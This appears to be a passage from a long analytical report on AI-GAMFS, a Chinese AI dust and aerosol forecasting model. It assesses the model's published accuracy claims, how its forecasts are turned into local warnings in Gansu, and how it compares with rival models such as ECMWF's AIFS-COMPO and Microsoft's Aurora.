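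Measured against MERRA-2, AI-GAMFS was consistently better than the Copernicus forecast. Its R was 0.10 higher and its RMSE 0.06 lower in the first two days, and its RMSE was still about 17% lower on the fifth day. Measured against AERONET, its lead was less consistent, with a lower RMSE at 34 of the 40 three-hour steps and a higher R at 27. This would be expected if an advantage from MERRA-2 explained some, but not all, of the AI model's lead.

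AI-GAMFS also had the lower RMSE at 63.6% of the sites, or about 189 of the 297. Most of those are in the United States, Europe, South America, Africa and South Asia. Gui and colleagues care most about dust forecasts for East Asia, but they do not list it among the regions where the model did best.

This is the most convincing test in the preprint, because the instruments measure the real atmosphere and the sample covers a full year. It supports a modest advantage over the Copernicus forecast for total aerosol worldwide. It doesn't establish the same advantage for dust, because the total also includes smoke, sulfate and sea salt. The instruments need a view of the sun, so they miss nights and cloudy days, and they measure the whole column of air instead of the part people breathe.

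The preprint has no equivalent test for surface dust. Such a test was possible, because Chinese cities measure PM10 every hour and PM10 is mostly dust during a severe storm.

### From "outperforms" to "comparable"

NASA's GEOS-FP is the forecast most directly comparable to AI-GAMFS. Both can start from the same analysis and give the same 54 quantities, so any difference between them comes from the forecasting step. This comparison also has the least data, because NASA kept its forecasts for only two weeks and the team was able to collect them only for July and August 2024.

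At longer lead times, AI-GAMFS outperformed GEOS-FP on everything but sea salt. During the first three days, GEOS-FP was ahead only for soot and organic carbon near the ground, and then only at certain times and when measured by R. The team also tracked a plume of Saharan dust across the Atlantic in late July, and AI-GAMFS had both the higher R and the lower RMSE.

July and August fall outside East Asia's main dust season, so these figures are almost no evidence of how well the system forecasts spring storms from the Gobi. MERRA-2 was again the reference. The developers acknowledge the short period and write that they need a longer record covering different seasons.

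The published claims are more cautious:

| Rival | Preprint, December 2024 | Nature abstract, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus forecast and regional dust models | AI-GAMFS is better for dust, and better than Copernicus for total aerosol | Ground-based observations suggest that it is better for optical depth and dust |
| GEOS-FP | AI-GAMFS is better for most aerosol quantities, including dust | It has a lower RMSE for total aerosol worldwide, comparable skill for dust, and better forecasts of surface aerosol components over the United States and China |

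The Nature abstract makes two important changes. It uses independent ground-based observations for the comparison with Copernicus and the regional models, which addresses much of the objection to MERRA-2. It also drops the claim to forecast dust better than GEOS-FP. The abstract gives no reason, but that lead rested on two summer months, and a longer test or a more independent reference could easily have removed it.

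The remaining gain over China is in "surface aerosol component forecasts". The abstract covers dust separately, so the phrase probably refers mainly to components such as sulfate and soot, which matter more for city smog than for sandstorms.

Matching GEOS-FP is still a considerable achievement for a program that runs on one graphics processor. For a weather service, though, AI-GAMFS's advantage over NASA's freely available dust forecast is that it can run more often, not that it forecasts dust better. Where the two differ in accuracy, the published evidence favours AI-GAMFS for aerosols other than dust.

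### Where does "10–30%" come from?

Duan told People's Daily that the model forecasts total aerosol and surface dust 10–30% more accurately than advanced international systems. The figure does not appear in the Nature abstract, in the China Meteorological Administration's notice about the article or in Xinhua's June story.

Some of the preprint's results fall within the range. The RMSE for total aerosol was 17% lower than the Copernicus forecast's on the fifth day. For dust optical depth at 72 hours, R was 11.7% higher than SILAM's and 17.9% higher than Copernicus's. The claim about total aerosol may come from these results, although the last two concern only dust.

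The claim about surface dust is harder to trace. The smallest improvement in the preprint is 38.8%, well above Duan's range. That range may come from a different test, perhaps in the full Nature article or at the Lanzhou institute, or Duan may have been speaking loosely about several measures at once.

"10–30% more accurate" is also unclear without a measure. A 20% improvement could mean that the average error fell from 100 micrograms to 80, or that the threat score rose from 0.30 to 0.36, in which case misses and false alarms would still outnumber correct forecasts of dust. If "advanced international systems" includes GEOS-FP, the published abstract does not support the claim for dust.

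### Does the model underestimate the strongest storms?

A model can score well on average and still do badly in the few storms that matter most. AI-GAMFS has two known weaknesses that could cause this, wind and smoothing.

The wind forecasts are weak, but the developers say better humidity and rain forecasts make up for some of the error. That may be true in summer, when they tested it, but it is less reassuring for a spring storm in the Gobi, where strong wind raises the dust and little rain falls.

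The researchers' main remedy is more training data, with snapshots closer together in time. They also plan to give the network several past snapshots instead of one. This could help with dust in particular, because the earlier snapshots would show whether it had rained over the desert in the previous hours.

Smoothing is a common problem in AI forecasts. When a storm's location is uncertain, a network can reduce its average error by spreading weaker dust over a wide area, like the third forecast in the ten-cell example. Harder and colleagues see slight smoothing in ECMWF's AI model for aerosols and gases, which they attribute partly to its coarser training data and partly to training that minimises RMSE. AI-GAMFS minimises the mean absolute error instead, but that also favours forecasts that underpredict rare events.

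Gui and colleagues reply that their model reduces the smoothing that usually appears at longer lead times. They show three-day forecasts from 26 July 2024 in which AI-GAMFS's maps resemble MERRA-2 more closely than GEOS-FP's do. The relay probably helps by reducing the number of steps, since each one can blur the map further. But one summer forecast is weak evidence. A better test would cover many storms and compare the highest dust values forecast with the highest that monitors measured.

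Researchers have studied extremes more in ordinary AI weather models, and their results conflict. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts three studies. Zhang and co-authors (not the team that studied Mongolian cyclones) concluded in 2026 that AI models are worse than physics-based ones at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Olivetti and Messori found in 2024 that AI models were slightly better for the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Biegert and co-authors found AI forecasts generally more informative.

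AI models may forecast record-breaking weather poorly because they have learned only from a few decades of past weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) points out that the equations of air motion work the same way above a historical record as below it. However, testing models only on days when a record fell favours any model that forecasts extremes too often, because the test never counts its false alarms. A list of more than ten successful dust forecasts has the same flaw.

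AI models mostly do better in newer studies. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored forecasts on how much useful information they contain after correction for systematic errors. By this measure, the AI model GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast for every variable, type of record and lead time in the study. Pangu-Weather, whose relay method AI-GAMFS uses, was also competitive, particularly for wind.

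*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) finds that AI ensembles missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The models' ranking on extremes depended on which data the researchers treated as correct, the same problem as with MERRA-2. When they used weather station measurements, AI models adjusted to ECMWF's operational data were clearly ahead.

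These results weaken the general claim that AI cannot forecast extremes. They are less helpful for AI-GAMFS, which issues a single forecast and so cannot show a small chance of a record. If AI-GAMFS regularly underestimated severe storms by 30%, forecasters could apply a correction like the one in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, but only if someone had measured the error.

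None of these studies covers dust, which is probably harder for an AI model to forecast than heat. Temperature changes fairly gradually, but dust can go from almost nothing to thousands of micrograms per cubic metre once the wind passes a threshold. Evidence from heat records may therefore make AI dust forecasts look more reliable than they are.

### The dust seasons of 2025 and 2026

Liu and Wang report that AI-GAMFS accurately forecast the April 2025 dust storm five days ahead, along with strong dust events in November 2025 and February 2026. The April storm was a good test because it came after the model's training data ended, and WMO called it China's worst in a decade, according to Meteorological Technology International's *WMO reports record dust storms in China and USA Mexico border*.

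That claim is impressive for April 2025, because five days before the dust rose, neither the cyclone that lifted it nor the wind that carried it to Hainan had developed. But Liu and Wang give no map, concentration or arrival time, and do not define "accurate". Forecasting some dust in northern China would be much less remarkable than forecasting heavy dust on a tropical island.

Accounts of the other events are no more precise. *China begins trial of faster, more detailed AI dust forecasting system* (Hu and Ma, 2025) says that an update during the November event closely matched observations, but it gives no figures either.

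In May 2026, An of the Asian dust centre told a scientific conference that the AI system had forecast dust more skilfully than several regional physics-based models in case studies. The cases included Saharan dust that reached Europe. An's summary contains no scores, and the evaluation is not independent because An co-wrote the AI-GAMFS preprint.

Other researchers have shown that a proper count is possible. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of a paper by Wang and Hua, describes threat scores for 14 strong dust events in East Asia in spring 2025. Wang and Hua tested a different AI model, and the summary does not compare it with AI-GAMFS.

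An outside group could do the same for AI-GAMFS, because the trained networks are public and NASA's past analyses remain available. It would need to run the model for every day of the two springs, not just the days with storms, and compare the results with PM10 monitor readings at a fixed threshold. This would provide the missing count of false alarms and show whether the model forecast the April 2025 dust over Hainan or only the storm in the north.

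## How does a global forecast become a local warning, and whom does it help?

A global forecast from AI-GAMFS passes through two offices in Lanzhou before it can affect a public warning in Gansu. Staff at the Lanzhou Institute of Arid Meteorology turn it into finer maps. Forecasters at the provincial observatory then weigh those maps against other evidence and decide what to publish. These forecasters are the model's direct users, but it is much less clear whether residents and travellers get better warnings, because neither office appears to have compared Gansu's warnings with and without the model.

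### The chain in Gansu

People's Daily describes most of the chain:

1. AI-GAMFS produces a five-day global forecast in 50-kilometre cells.
2. The institute's staff downscale dust optical depth, dust concentration and other quantities to 5-kilometre cells and draw maps of the results.
3. The institute sends the data in real time to a server at the Lanzhou Central Meteorological Observatory, the forecasting office of Gansu's weather service.
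4. Forecasters at the observatory compare several physics-based and AI models and apply their knowledge of local weather.
5. The observatory or a county weather office publishes a forecast or warning, often with advice.

The fourth step makes it hard to credit or blame the model, because a forecaster can ignore a good AI forecast or correct a bad one, and the public sees only the final wording.

The National Meteorological Center in Beijing also uses AI-GAMFS alongside other models. An, who works there, describes a group of models that forecast how much dust leaves the ground and how much settles, as well as its concentration and optical depth. AI-GAMFS does not forecast emission or settling, so forecasters who need them still depend on physics-based models.

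### What can downscaling add?

Hu and Ma report that AI products with 50-kilometre cells were suited to tracking dust over large regions but too coarse for local forecasts and public services. A cell that size covers 2,500 square kilometres and can contain a city, a river valley and the surrounding mountains, all with the same dust value. It would divide into 100 cells 5 kilometres wide. AI-GAMFS's cells are about 56 kilometres wide near Lanzhou, so each would divide into about 125.

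The simplest way to fill in a finer map is interpolation, which draws a smooth slope between known values. Suppose two neighbouring coarse cells, with centres 50 kilometres apart, have 200 and 600 micrograms of dust per cubic metre. Interpolation raises the value by 40 micrograms every 5 kilometres between the centres. The result looks more detailed but contains no new information. If the real plume has a sharp edge, the edge could be anywhere between the two centres.

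**Statistical downscaling** adds information from past observations. A program learns how measurements at particular places differed from the coarse values, and applies those differences to new forecasts. A simple version is:

local value = a + b × coarse value + c × local feature

The local feature might be altitude. The program sets a, b and c to fit the past data. In an invented example, monitors in a valley have usually recorded 1.4 times the coarse forecast, and monitors in the nearby hills 0.6 times. A coarse forecast of 500 micrograms then becomes 700 in the valley and 300 in the hills. If the valley and the hills each cover half of the cell, the average is still 500.

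This method can capture lasting effects of terrain, and a more complex program can also account for wind direction. The method needs reliable local measurements, but Lanzhou University's *沙尘灾害天气监测与预报预警的关键技术* (2024), a summary of a dust-warning project, describes poor monitoring in remote and border areas. The simple ratios in the example also cannot restore a storm that the global model missed, because multiplying a forecast of zero dust by 1.4 gives zero.

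People's Daily compares getting a local forecast from a global one to enlarging part of a wide-angle phone photo. But software that sharpens a blurred face can give the person features that are common in other photos but not their own. A neural network that produces sharp dust maps can likewise put a realistic plume in the wrong valley.

Statistical methods can also correct physics-based models. In *Improving dust aerosol simulation over northern China*, Sha, Li and colleagues combine updated versions of such models with machine learning that adjusts their output.

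**Dynamical downscaling** uses a regional physics-based model with small cells. The global forecast supplies the weather at the region's edges, and the regional model recalculates the wind and dust inside the region. It can simulate wind speeding up through a mountain gap and raising dust that the global model left out. The China Meteorological Administration's 2025 dust model already does something similar. It takes large-scale weather from Chinese and American global models and calculates dust in cells about 17 kilometres wide.

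*Impacts of mesh refinement on the simulation of a long-range transported extreme dust storm* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses another physics-based approach, a single global model with smaller cells over a chosen region. This avoids joining two separate models at the region's edge.

If halving the width of a physics-based model's grid cells takes about eight times as much computing, making them a tenth as wide takes about 1,000 times as much for the same area. Northwest China covers roughly 3 million square kilometres, or 0.6% of the Earth's surface. Running such a model for the northwest with 5-kilometre cells would therefore take about six times as much computing as running it for the whole world with 50-kilometre cells. An institute that did this would lose most of the time that AI-GAMFS saves.

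A 5-kilometre model would also need good maps of the ground. According to Lanzhou University, most dust-emission formulas consider only desert surfaces and neglect or underestimate dust from pasture, sparse grassland, farmland and dry lake beds. Even at that resolution, a model using such a formula would still miss or underestimate dust from a ploughed field.

The Lanzhou institute probably uses a statistical method or interpolation. People's Daily reports that the institute's staff process the dust values directly, and AI-GAMFS does not supply the dust heights or soil moisture that a regional physics-based model would use. But neither People's Daily nor Hu and Ma name the method. The institute does not appear to have published a description of the method or any error figures for the maps, although a Chinese journal may contain such a description.

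"5 kilometres" is the size of the cells, and without error figures readers can't tell how accurate the maps are. The institute could test the maps against readings from monitors it had not used to make them, and compare the errors with those of simple interpolation. If the errors were similar, the extra detail would not have made the maps more accurate.

AI-GAMFS gives one snapshot every three hours, which also limits the value of small cells. In that time, a wind of 10 metres per second carries dust 108 kilometres, across more than 20 of the small cells. The China Meteorological Administration's physics-based model gives hourly results for the first three days, so it may be more useful to someone who wants to know when dust will reach a particular road.

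### The dust of November 2025

The best-documented case from the Lanzhou trial is a dust event on 23 and 24 November 2025. According to Hu and Ma, floating dust formed in the basin of southern Xinjiang and blowing sand appeared in eastern Xinjiang. The plume then spread through Qinghai, Gansu, Ningxia and other parts of northern China.

Public warnings came later than the AI model's first signals:

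| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 20–21 November | The AI model produced its first signals, counting back two to three days from 23 November |
| Early on 22 November | The AI model produced an update that, according to Hu and Ma, closely matched observations on the ground |
| 22 November, 17:30 | Sunan county in western Gansu issued a cold-wave warning that mentioned gusts of up to force 8 and dust the next day |
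| 23 November, 11:34 | The Lanzhou observatory issued a blue sandstorm warning for the next 24 hours; blue is the mildest colour on Chinese weather warnings |
| 23–24 November | Dust affected parts of nine provinces and regions, from southern Xinjiang to central Shandong |

Xinhua wrote in June 2026 that people in Gansu receive precise warnings days before a storm. In this case, the observatory issued its sandstorm warning on the day the event began. Ordinary forecasts may have mentioned dust earlier, and a forecaster may sensibly wait until a storm is close before issuing a formal warning. The AI model's forecast went first to forecasters, giving them two or three days to prepare, but the public did not automatically get as much notice.

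The warning seems to have been slightly too strong. It predicted a sandstorm in the north of Wuwei, a city in the Hexi Corridor, a long lowland in western Gansu. The China Meteorological Administration classed the event as blowing sand and named no place with a sandstorm, as it did for most other events that year. The warning also covered all five cities of the corridor, but the official record lists only central and eastern Gansu among the main areas affected. Since the forecasters used several models, this does not show that AI-GAMFS made the same errors.

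The match with observations on 22 November is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the official event began only the next day. If the observations came mainly from Xinjiang, the forecast was an easy one, because dust was frequent there that month. Xinjiang's environment department (新疆维吾尔自治区生态环境厅), in *2025年11月和1-11月自治区96县（市、区）环境空气质量状况及排名*, counted 1,254 dust days across 96 counties and cities that November, an average of 13 each, compared with about two in November 2024. Eight of these places, including Hotan County, had dust every day of the month, so anyone could have correctly predicted dust there on 22 November without a model.

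Predicting when the plume would reach Gansu, and how thick it would be, was much harder. Hu and Ma's report gives no arrival times or concentrations, but it includes two of the new system's forecast maps, captioned 7:30 pm on 23 November and 4:30 am on 24 November. AI-GAMFS produces snapshots for those hours in Greenwich time but not in Beijing time, which is eight hours ahead. The captions may therefore give Greenwich time by mistake, or the institute may have interpolated between snapshots. If the captions are wrong, an eight-hour error on a public map would matter far more than the difference between 50-kilometre and 5-kilometre resolution.

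A larger dust event followed from 26 to 28 November, reaching Shanghai and northern Zhejiang. A sandstorm hit Minqin, a county in northern Wuwei, as forecasters had predicted for the area three days earlier. This was a harder test for the new system because the dust travelled farther and was stronger in places. Hu and Ma published their reports on 9 and 12 December but described only the earlier event.

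A successful forecast in November would still be notable. Yue Ping, a researcher at the institute, told Hu and Ma that summer and autumn events are weaker, come mainly from distant sources and remain difficult to forecast.

The trial reportedly started either at the end of October (People's Daily) or in late November (Hu and Ma). The October date fits this case better, because the system must have been running by about 20 or 21 November to give the first signals. Both dates could be right if the institute installed the model in October and began a later stage of testing in November.

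### Did the model forecast three major storms five days ahead?

In Xinhua's report of 5 March 2026, Liu and Wang credited AI-GAMFS with accurate five-day forecasts in April 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. They added that these forecasts supported the discussions in which forecasters agree on an official forecast.

The November claim is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Hu and Ma report signals two to three days ahead, not five, and the China Meteorological Administration classed both of that month's events only as blowing sand. Liu and Wang may have meant the second event, when a few places had sandstorms, or the model may have shown some dust five days ahead but a clear signal only later. Publishing the forecasts made for the same hour on each of the five preceding days would settle the question.

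Any success in April 2025 was due to the global model alone, because the Lanzhou trial had not begun. Basart confirms that the Beijing dust centre's forecasts for February 2026 were accurate, but does not confirm that AI-GAMFS produced them.

### Who has adopted AI-GAMFS?

Besides the National Meteorological Center, 12 provincial or regional weather services were using the model by July 2025. WMO names five of them, those of Xinjiang, Ningxia, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Shaanxi, all in or near the main dust regions. Xinhua still gave the number as "over 10" in June 2026, so there is no clear sign that it grew during that year.

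Gansu was on the 2025 list, so its weather service had the global model before the Lanzhou trial. The trial added the finer maps. None of these accounts describes how often provincial forecasters consult the model or change a forecast because of it.

Other countries can get the forecasts mainly through MAZU, a cloud platform for early warnings that the China Meteorological Administration named after a Chinese sea goddess. Liu and Wang report that AI-GAMFS is now on the platform and has begun to provide forecasts worldwide. This could help a weather service that has no aerosol model of its own, but neither Xinhua report names a foreign service that has based a dust warning on AI-GAMFS.

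China is promoting its warning technology abroad in other ways. China Daily's *Initiatives boost early weather warnings* (2026) reports that the administration launched a satellite tool under the MAZU name in July and that China delivered an upgraded early-warning system to Djibouti, in East Africa. The delivery does not show that forecasters in Djibouti use AI-GAMFS.

Djibouti shows why a global forecast is only a start. The country covers about 23,000 square kilometres, or roughly six of the model's cells. Its forecasters could not use Lanzhou's finer maps, because those cover northwest China, and would have to develop their own from local measurements.

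WMO's dust centre in Barcelona has a simpler solution for places with few instruments. Basart describes its daily maps for African countries, which use colours to show the dust level expected in each area over the next two days. The centre combines up to 15 forecasting systems with records of past dust. The records matter because the same concentration may be routine in a desert town and exceptional on the coast. The maps omit local detail, but they avoid implying more precision than the forecasts have.

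WMO (2026) is cautious about AI in its July bulletin on airborne dust, concluding that it could improve forecasts but needs more research.

### Which public services exist?

The June 2026 reports mix services that people already receive with ideas for the future. Readers can often tell them apart by looking at what AI-GAMFS calculates. The model gives the total mass of dust near the ground, but not the particles' size, electric charge or allergen content.

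| Service | Status in the press reports | What it would need beyond AI-GAMFS |
|---|---|---|
| Dust forecasts | In use, with the model as one reference | Other models, observations and a forecaster's judgement |
| Advice on masks, scarves and driving speed | In use, but no report links the messages to the model | A warning level and standard advice |
| Alerts for people with allergies | Duan Haixia says the model can provide them; Xinhua presents them as current; no example | Measurements of allergens and a way to reach those at risk |
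| Hospital planning | The same; no hospital named | Records of past visits |
| Power-line maintenance | Proposed | Particle size, charge and settling speed |
| Irrigation timing | Proposed | A crop-growth model and data on soil and water |
| Wildfire warnings | Proposed | Data on vegetation, dryness and fires |

Smoke forecasts are a more realistic use of AI-GAMFS than wildfire warnings. The model forecasts soot and organic carbon, which are important parts of smoke, so it could help predict where smoke will drift. But it has no input for dry vegetation or the outbreak of a fire.

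Hospitals could plausibly use dust forecasts for planning, but weather services would need partners to make this work. In *Guidelines on Sand and Dust Storm Mitigation*, Nickovic, Vukovic Vimic and colleagues (2025) advise weather services on "impact-based" warnings, which describe what the weather will do to people as well as the weather itself. For example, a forecast of 1,000 micrograms of dust becomes a warning that a certain road will be dangerous from noon to four. Nickovic and colleagues stress that weather services cannot provide such warnings alone because they need outside expertise and data, such as where vulnerable people live.

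The story of Ding Tingting, the student in the People's Daily report, is evidence that the basic service exists, but it is a single anecdote. The report does not include anyone who received a wrong forecast or none at all.

Her warnings cannot be credited to the AI model alone. A forecaster would have consulted several models before a warning reached her phone, and the same message might have gone out without AI-GAMFS. China had a national standard for sandstorm warnings by 2012. The advice to drivers was not new either. Sunan county attached similar standard advice to drive safely when it warned of icy roads on 23 November 2025.

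People who live in the driest areas and travellers need different services. In 2025, parts of western Gansu had more than 50 days with dust, while the China Meteorological Administration counted 17 events nationwide. A system that forecast all 17 could still miss much of the dust that residents deal with.

### Do dust warnings reduce accidents, illness or losses?

Warnings probably bring some benefit, because drivers can slow down or postpone a trip and people with asthma can stay inside. But the accounts of AI-GAMFS contain no measured fall in crashes, hospital visits or economic losses, and Xinhua gives no data for its statement that people in Gansu are "better prepared than ever".

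Basart gives the most specific example, the storm of 20–22 February 2026, when authorities closed roads and tourist sites and airlines delayed or cancelled flights. She writes that warnings from the Beijing centre effectively supported local governments, transport authorities and the public, but she does not estimate how many accidents or illnesses they prevented. The economic benefit is also hard to measure, because a closed road is a cost of the storm as well as a sign that someone acted on the danger.

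The possible health benefit depends heavily on timing, and a forecast that gets the day right but the hour wrong gives much less protection. Basart cites PM10 levels of up to 3,000 micrograms per cubic metre in intense storms, compared with the World Health Organization's recommended 24-hour average limit of 45. One hour at 3,000 adds 125 to the daily average, almost three times the limit, even if the air is clean for the other 23 hours. Someone who stays indoors during the worst hour can therefore avoid much of the day's exposure, provided that the building keeps most of the dust out.

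False alarms matter too. Forecasters often judge the value of a warning by comparing the cost of acting on it with the loss that the action prevents:

total cost = C × (hits + false alarms) + L × misses

C is the cost of acting once, and L is the loss when dust arrives and nobody has acted. In a hypothetical season, forecasters predict 11 of 12 dust events, and acting always prevents the loss. The table uses invented costs, with L set at 10.

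| Action | One false alarm | 22 false alarms | No warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, such as carrying a mask (C = 1) | 22 | 43 | 120 |
| Expensive, such as closing a road (C = 5) | 70 | 175 | 120 |

Carrying a mask is worthwhile even if many warnings are false alarms, but closing a road is worthwhile only if false alarms are rare. With 22 false alarms, the warnings cost more than they save. The Lanzhou institute's record doesn't include a count of false alarms, so it cannot show whether the model helps with expensive decisions.

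A simple comparison of harm before and after the trial would be misleading. China had 14 dust events in the spring of 2025, and the forestry authority counted eight in the spring of 2026. Crashes and hospital visits could have fallen in 2026 simply because there was less dust.

Researchers could instead compare days with similar dust and traffic, some with a warning and some without. Days just above and just below the warning threshold would be especially useful, because the danger is almost the same but only the days above it have a warning. Researchers could also compare the change in crashes on dusty days in Gansu with the change in a similar province. If crashes fell by 30% in Gansu and by 20% in the other province, the warnings could account for at most about ten percentage points of the drop, assuming other conditions changed in the same way in both places.

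Those studies would measure the value of warnings in general. The AI model's contribution is harder to isolate because Ningxia, Shaanxi, Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang also use the model, which makes them poor comparisons for Gansu. The Lanzhou observatory could measure that contribution directly with little extra work. On each day with a risk of dust, a forecaster would write a provisional warning before opening the AI maps and a final one afterwards. After a season or two, the observatory could check both versions against its monitors and count how often the maps had made the warning better, worse or no different.

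## How do other AI dust forecasts compare?

Several other AI systems forecast dust or PM10 over China, but nobody appears to have compared them with AI-GAMFS on the same storms. The systems differ mainly in how much of a traditional forecast the AI replaces. AIFS-COMPO and Aurora use a neural network for the whole forecast, as AI-GAMFS does. AI-DUST and AirMPA get their weather inputs from a separate AI model. OmniPM-Net and a system for Shaanxi province use AI to improve the output of other models.

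### ECMWF's AIFS-COMPO

AIFS-COMPO comes from ECMWF, which also runs the Copernicus forecast. Harder and colleagues trained it to forecast 187 quantities every three hours, compared with 54 for AI-GAMFS. The 187 include weather, gases such as ozone, dust optical depth and PM10, but not the concentration of dust near the ground, which users have to judge from PM10. The model's cells are about 80 kilometres wide, and each covers roughly twice the area of an AI-GAMFS cell.

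Each run starts from two snapshots three hours apart, which together show where a plume is heading, while AI-GAMFS starts from only one. Neither model takes soil moisture or emissions as input, so both have to infer rising dust from the weather. Harder and colleagues say they would like to add emissions as an input.

A five-day forecast takes 40 runs of the network, each starting from the output of the one before. AI-GAMFS limits the build-up of errors by taking longer steps. ECMWF instead trained its model to cope with the build-up, in three stages:

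1. **Reanalysis.** The network learned single steps from the Copernicus reanalysis for 2003 to 2023.
2. **Recent operational data.** It then learned from Copernicus analyses and short forecasts for 2019 to 2023, which come from newer versions of the physics-based model.
3. **Chains of steps.** Finally, the program ran up to 24 steps in a row, or three days, and adjusted the network to reduce the errors that built up.

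Harder and colleagues compared the network with station measurements after each stage. After the first stage, its correlation with measured PM10 fell almost to zero by the second day of the forecast. The second stage made its errors much steadier, but the physics-based Copernicus model was still more accurate. The network became more accurate than Copernicus only after the third stage.

That result matters for AI-GAMFS because its developers trained it only on a reanalysis and on single steps. This limited training probably affects AI-GAMFS less than it did AIFS-COMPO. In its developers' test, starting from GEOS-FP instead of MERRA-2 made its dust forecasts less accurate only for the first 48 hours. The relay also needs only ten runs to reach the fifth day. Even so, a final round of training on GEOS-FP data and on chains of steps might improve its forecasts.

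The ECMWF team tested the finished model on all of 2024, using measurements not used in training. It forecast total optical depth at the AERONET sites more accurately than the Copernicus model. For PM10 and particles under 2.5 micrometres, the team used stations in North America, Europe and China, including more than 1,700 in Chinese cities. The AI model had a lower RMSE than the Copernicus model in four of the six comparisons and about the same in the other two. Its largest gains were in China.

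The AI model did worse on dust when the team judged it against the Copernicus analysis. It didn't match the physics-based model on dust optical depth until about the third day of the forecast, and its PM10 forecasts were slightly worse on all five days. This is probably partly because the analysis comes from the same physics-based model, so that model's early forecasts share the analysis's errors. The analysis also covers deserts and oceans, while the Chinese stations are in cities.

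Neither test isolates dust storms. A full-year average mostly reflects ordinary pollution, and the team's two case studies covered a North American wildfire season and the Antarctic ozone hole. The team also gave optical depth and particles less weight than ozone in training.

### Microsoft's Aurora

Aurora is a general model of the atmosphere and oceans. Researchers at Microsoft and several universities adapted it to separate tasks, including forecasting air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclones. They first trained it on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then trained a version for pollution on Copernicus data (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024, *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*).

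The two steps are meant to make up for a shortage of examples. The Copernicus analyses the team used begin only in October 2017. A network that already approximates how air moves needs fewer examples to learn how pollution moves with it. The general training improved the pollution forecasts by an average of 54% compared with training a network from scratch. AI-GAMFS also has few severe dust storms to learn from, and its developers could try the same approach.

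Aurora's pollution version forecasts five gases and three sizes of particle, including PM10, up to five days ahead on a grid of about 40 kilometres. It does not forecast dust separately. Bodnar and colleagues compared it with the Copernicus forecast from May to November 2022, using the Copernicus analysis as the correct answer. Aurora matched or beat the Copernicus forecast on 74% of targets (combinations of quantity, height and lead time). For forecasts three days ahead, it did so on 89%.

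Those percentages are a poor measure of how well Aurora forecasts dust. Most of the targets concern gases, because Aurora forecasts them at many heights. Each win also counts equally, whether the gain is 1% or 30%. And the test began after most of China's spring dust season was over.

The paper does include one sandstorm, which struck Iraq on 13 June 2022. Aurora forecast the storm's PM10 levels one day ahead, a short lead time, about as accurately as the Copernicus model did. The storm came after the training data ended, so the network could not have memorised it.

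*Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* (2025), which presents a rival model, SynCast, gives a less favourable picture of Aurora. In its examples, Aurora captures the broad pattern of pollution but blurs some dust plumes in PM10 and misses others. One set of examples, for finer particles, covers 12 and 13 June 2022, the time of the Iraqi storm. Both papers rely on selected cases and on Copernicus data, so neither shows how often Aurora misses a storm.

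Bodnar and colleagues also give a speed-up of roughly 50,000 times over the Copernicus system, far more than the "over 100 times" claimed for China's system. Their ratio evidently counts processors as well as time. Aurora needs about 1.1 seconds per forecast hour on one graphics processor, or 132 seconds for five days. ECMWF gives 1,000 seconds for the Copernicus run, so Aurora is less than eight times faster in elapsed time. Multiplying those 1,000 seconds by the run's 8,000 processors and dividing by 132 gives about 61,000, which is close to the published ratio.

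### Is AI-GAMFS the "world's first"?

WMO's *AI-driven Global Aerosol-Meteorology Forecasting System* (2025) describes AI-GAMFS as the world's first system of its kind. This is true only if "its kind" means global AI models that forecast dust and other aerosol types separately.

Microsoft's team released its first paper on Aurora in May 2024, the same month work on AI-GAMFS began. Aurora already forecast weather and particles together globally. *Offline Meteorology-Pollution Coupling Global Air Pollution Forecasting Model with Bilinear Pooling* (2025) calls Aurora the first neural network to forecast global air pollution from start to finish.

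The headline of Liu and Wang's Xinhua report in March 2026 went further and called AI-GAMFS the world's first AI model for aerosol forecasting. That is wrong even if Aurora does not count. *DustNet* (2024), which describes a neural network that forecasts Saharan dust one day ahead, appeared six months before the AI-GAMFS preprint.

AI-GAMFS forecasts dust and four other kinds of aerosol separately, which none of the other global AI models discussed here did earlier. Aurora gives the total mass of particles in each size range. Chinese forecasters were using AI-GAMFS in their daily work by July 2025, while Bodnar and colleagues report tests of Aurora on past data.

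DustWatcher, a similar model from Lanzhou University, followed AI-GAMFS within months. Du and Chen (2025) presented it at a conference in April 2025, in *Deep Learning for Accurate Global Dust Aerosol forecasting*. It forecasts dust at three-hour intervals up to seven days ahead, two days further than AI-GAMFS, on a grid of the same size. They trained it on 41 years of reanalysis and report that it beats leading global and regional systems for most aerosol quantities, but they give no scores in their summary.

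Harder and colleagues claim that AIFS-COMPO is the first AI model to forecast a wide range of gases and particles worldwide every three hours. That can be true alongside the narrow claim of a different first for AI-GAMFS.

### Dust models that take their weather from AI

A forecasting centre can also use one AI model to forecast the weather and another to calculate dust or pollution. In July 2026, WMO described this as an emerging approach to dust forecasting. Its main advantage is that the centre can switch to a better weather model without rebuilding the dust model. AI-GAMFS calculates its own wind, which is one of its weaknesses, and has no simple way to use better winds from elsewhere.

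AI-DUST, which Wang and Hua tested on 14 strong East Asian dust events in spring 2025, takes its weather from an AI forecast but uses a physics-based scheme to calculate how much dust leaves the ground. Such a scheme can include a wind threshold and soil conditions, which AI-GAMFS lacks. Because the test covered only strong events, it doesn't show how often AI-DUST predicts dust on quiet days.

The approach has its own weakness, because AI weather models tend to smooth out strong winds and dust emission depends on the peaks. If the threshold friction velocity is 0.30 metres per second, as in the earlier example, and the true friction velocity is 0.40 over half of an area and 0.18 over the other half, sand moves in the windy half. But a smoothed forecast gives 0.29 everywhere, which is just below the threshold, so the formula produces no dust. The loss is smaller with stronger winds. If the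 true values are 0.50 and 0.30, smoothing them to 0.40 cuts the flow of sand by 23% in Kawamura's formula. A team could correct for this by adjusting the winds or the threshold, but it would have to measure the smoothing first.

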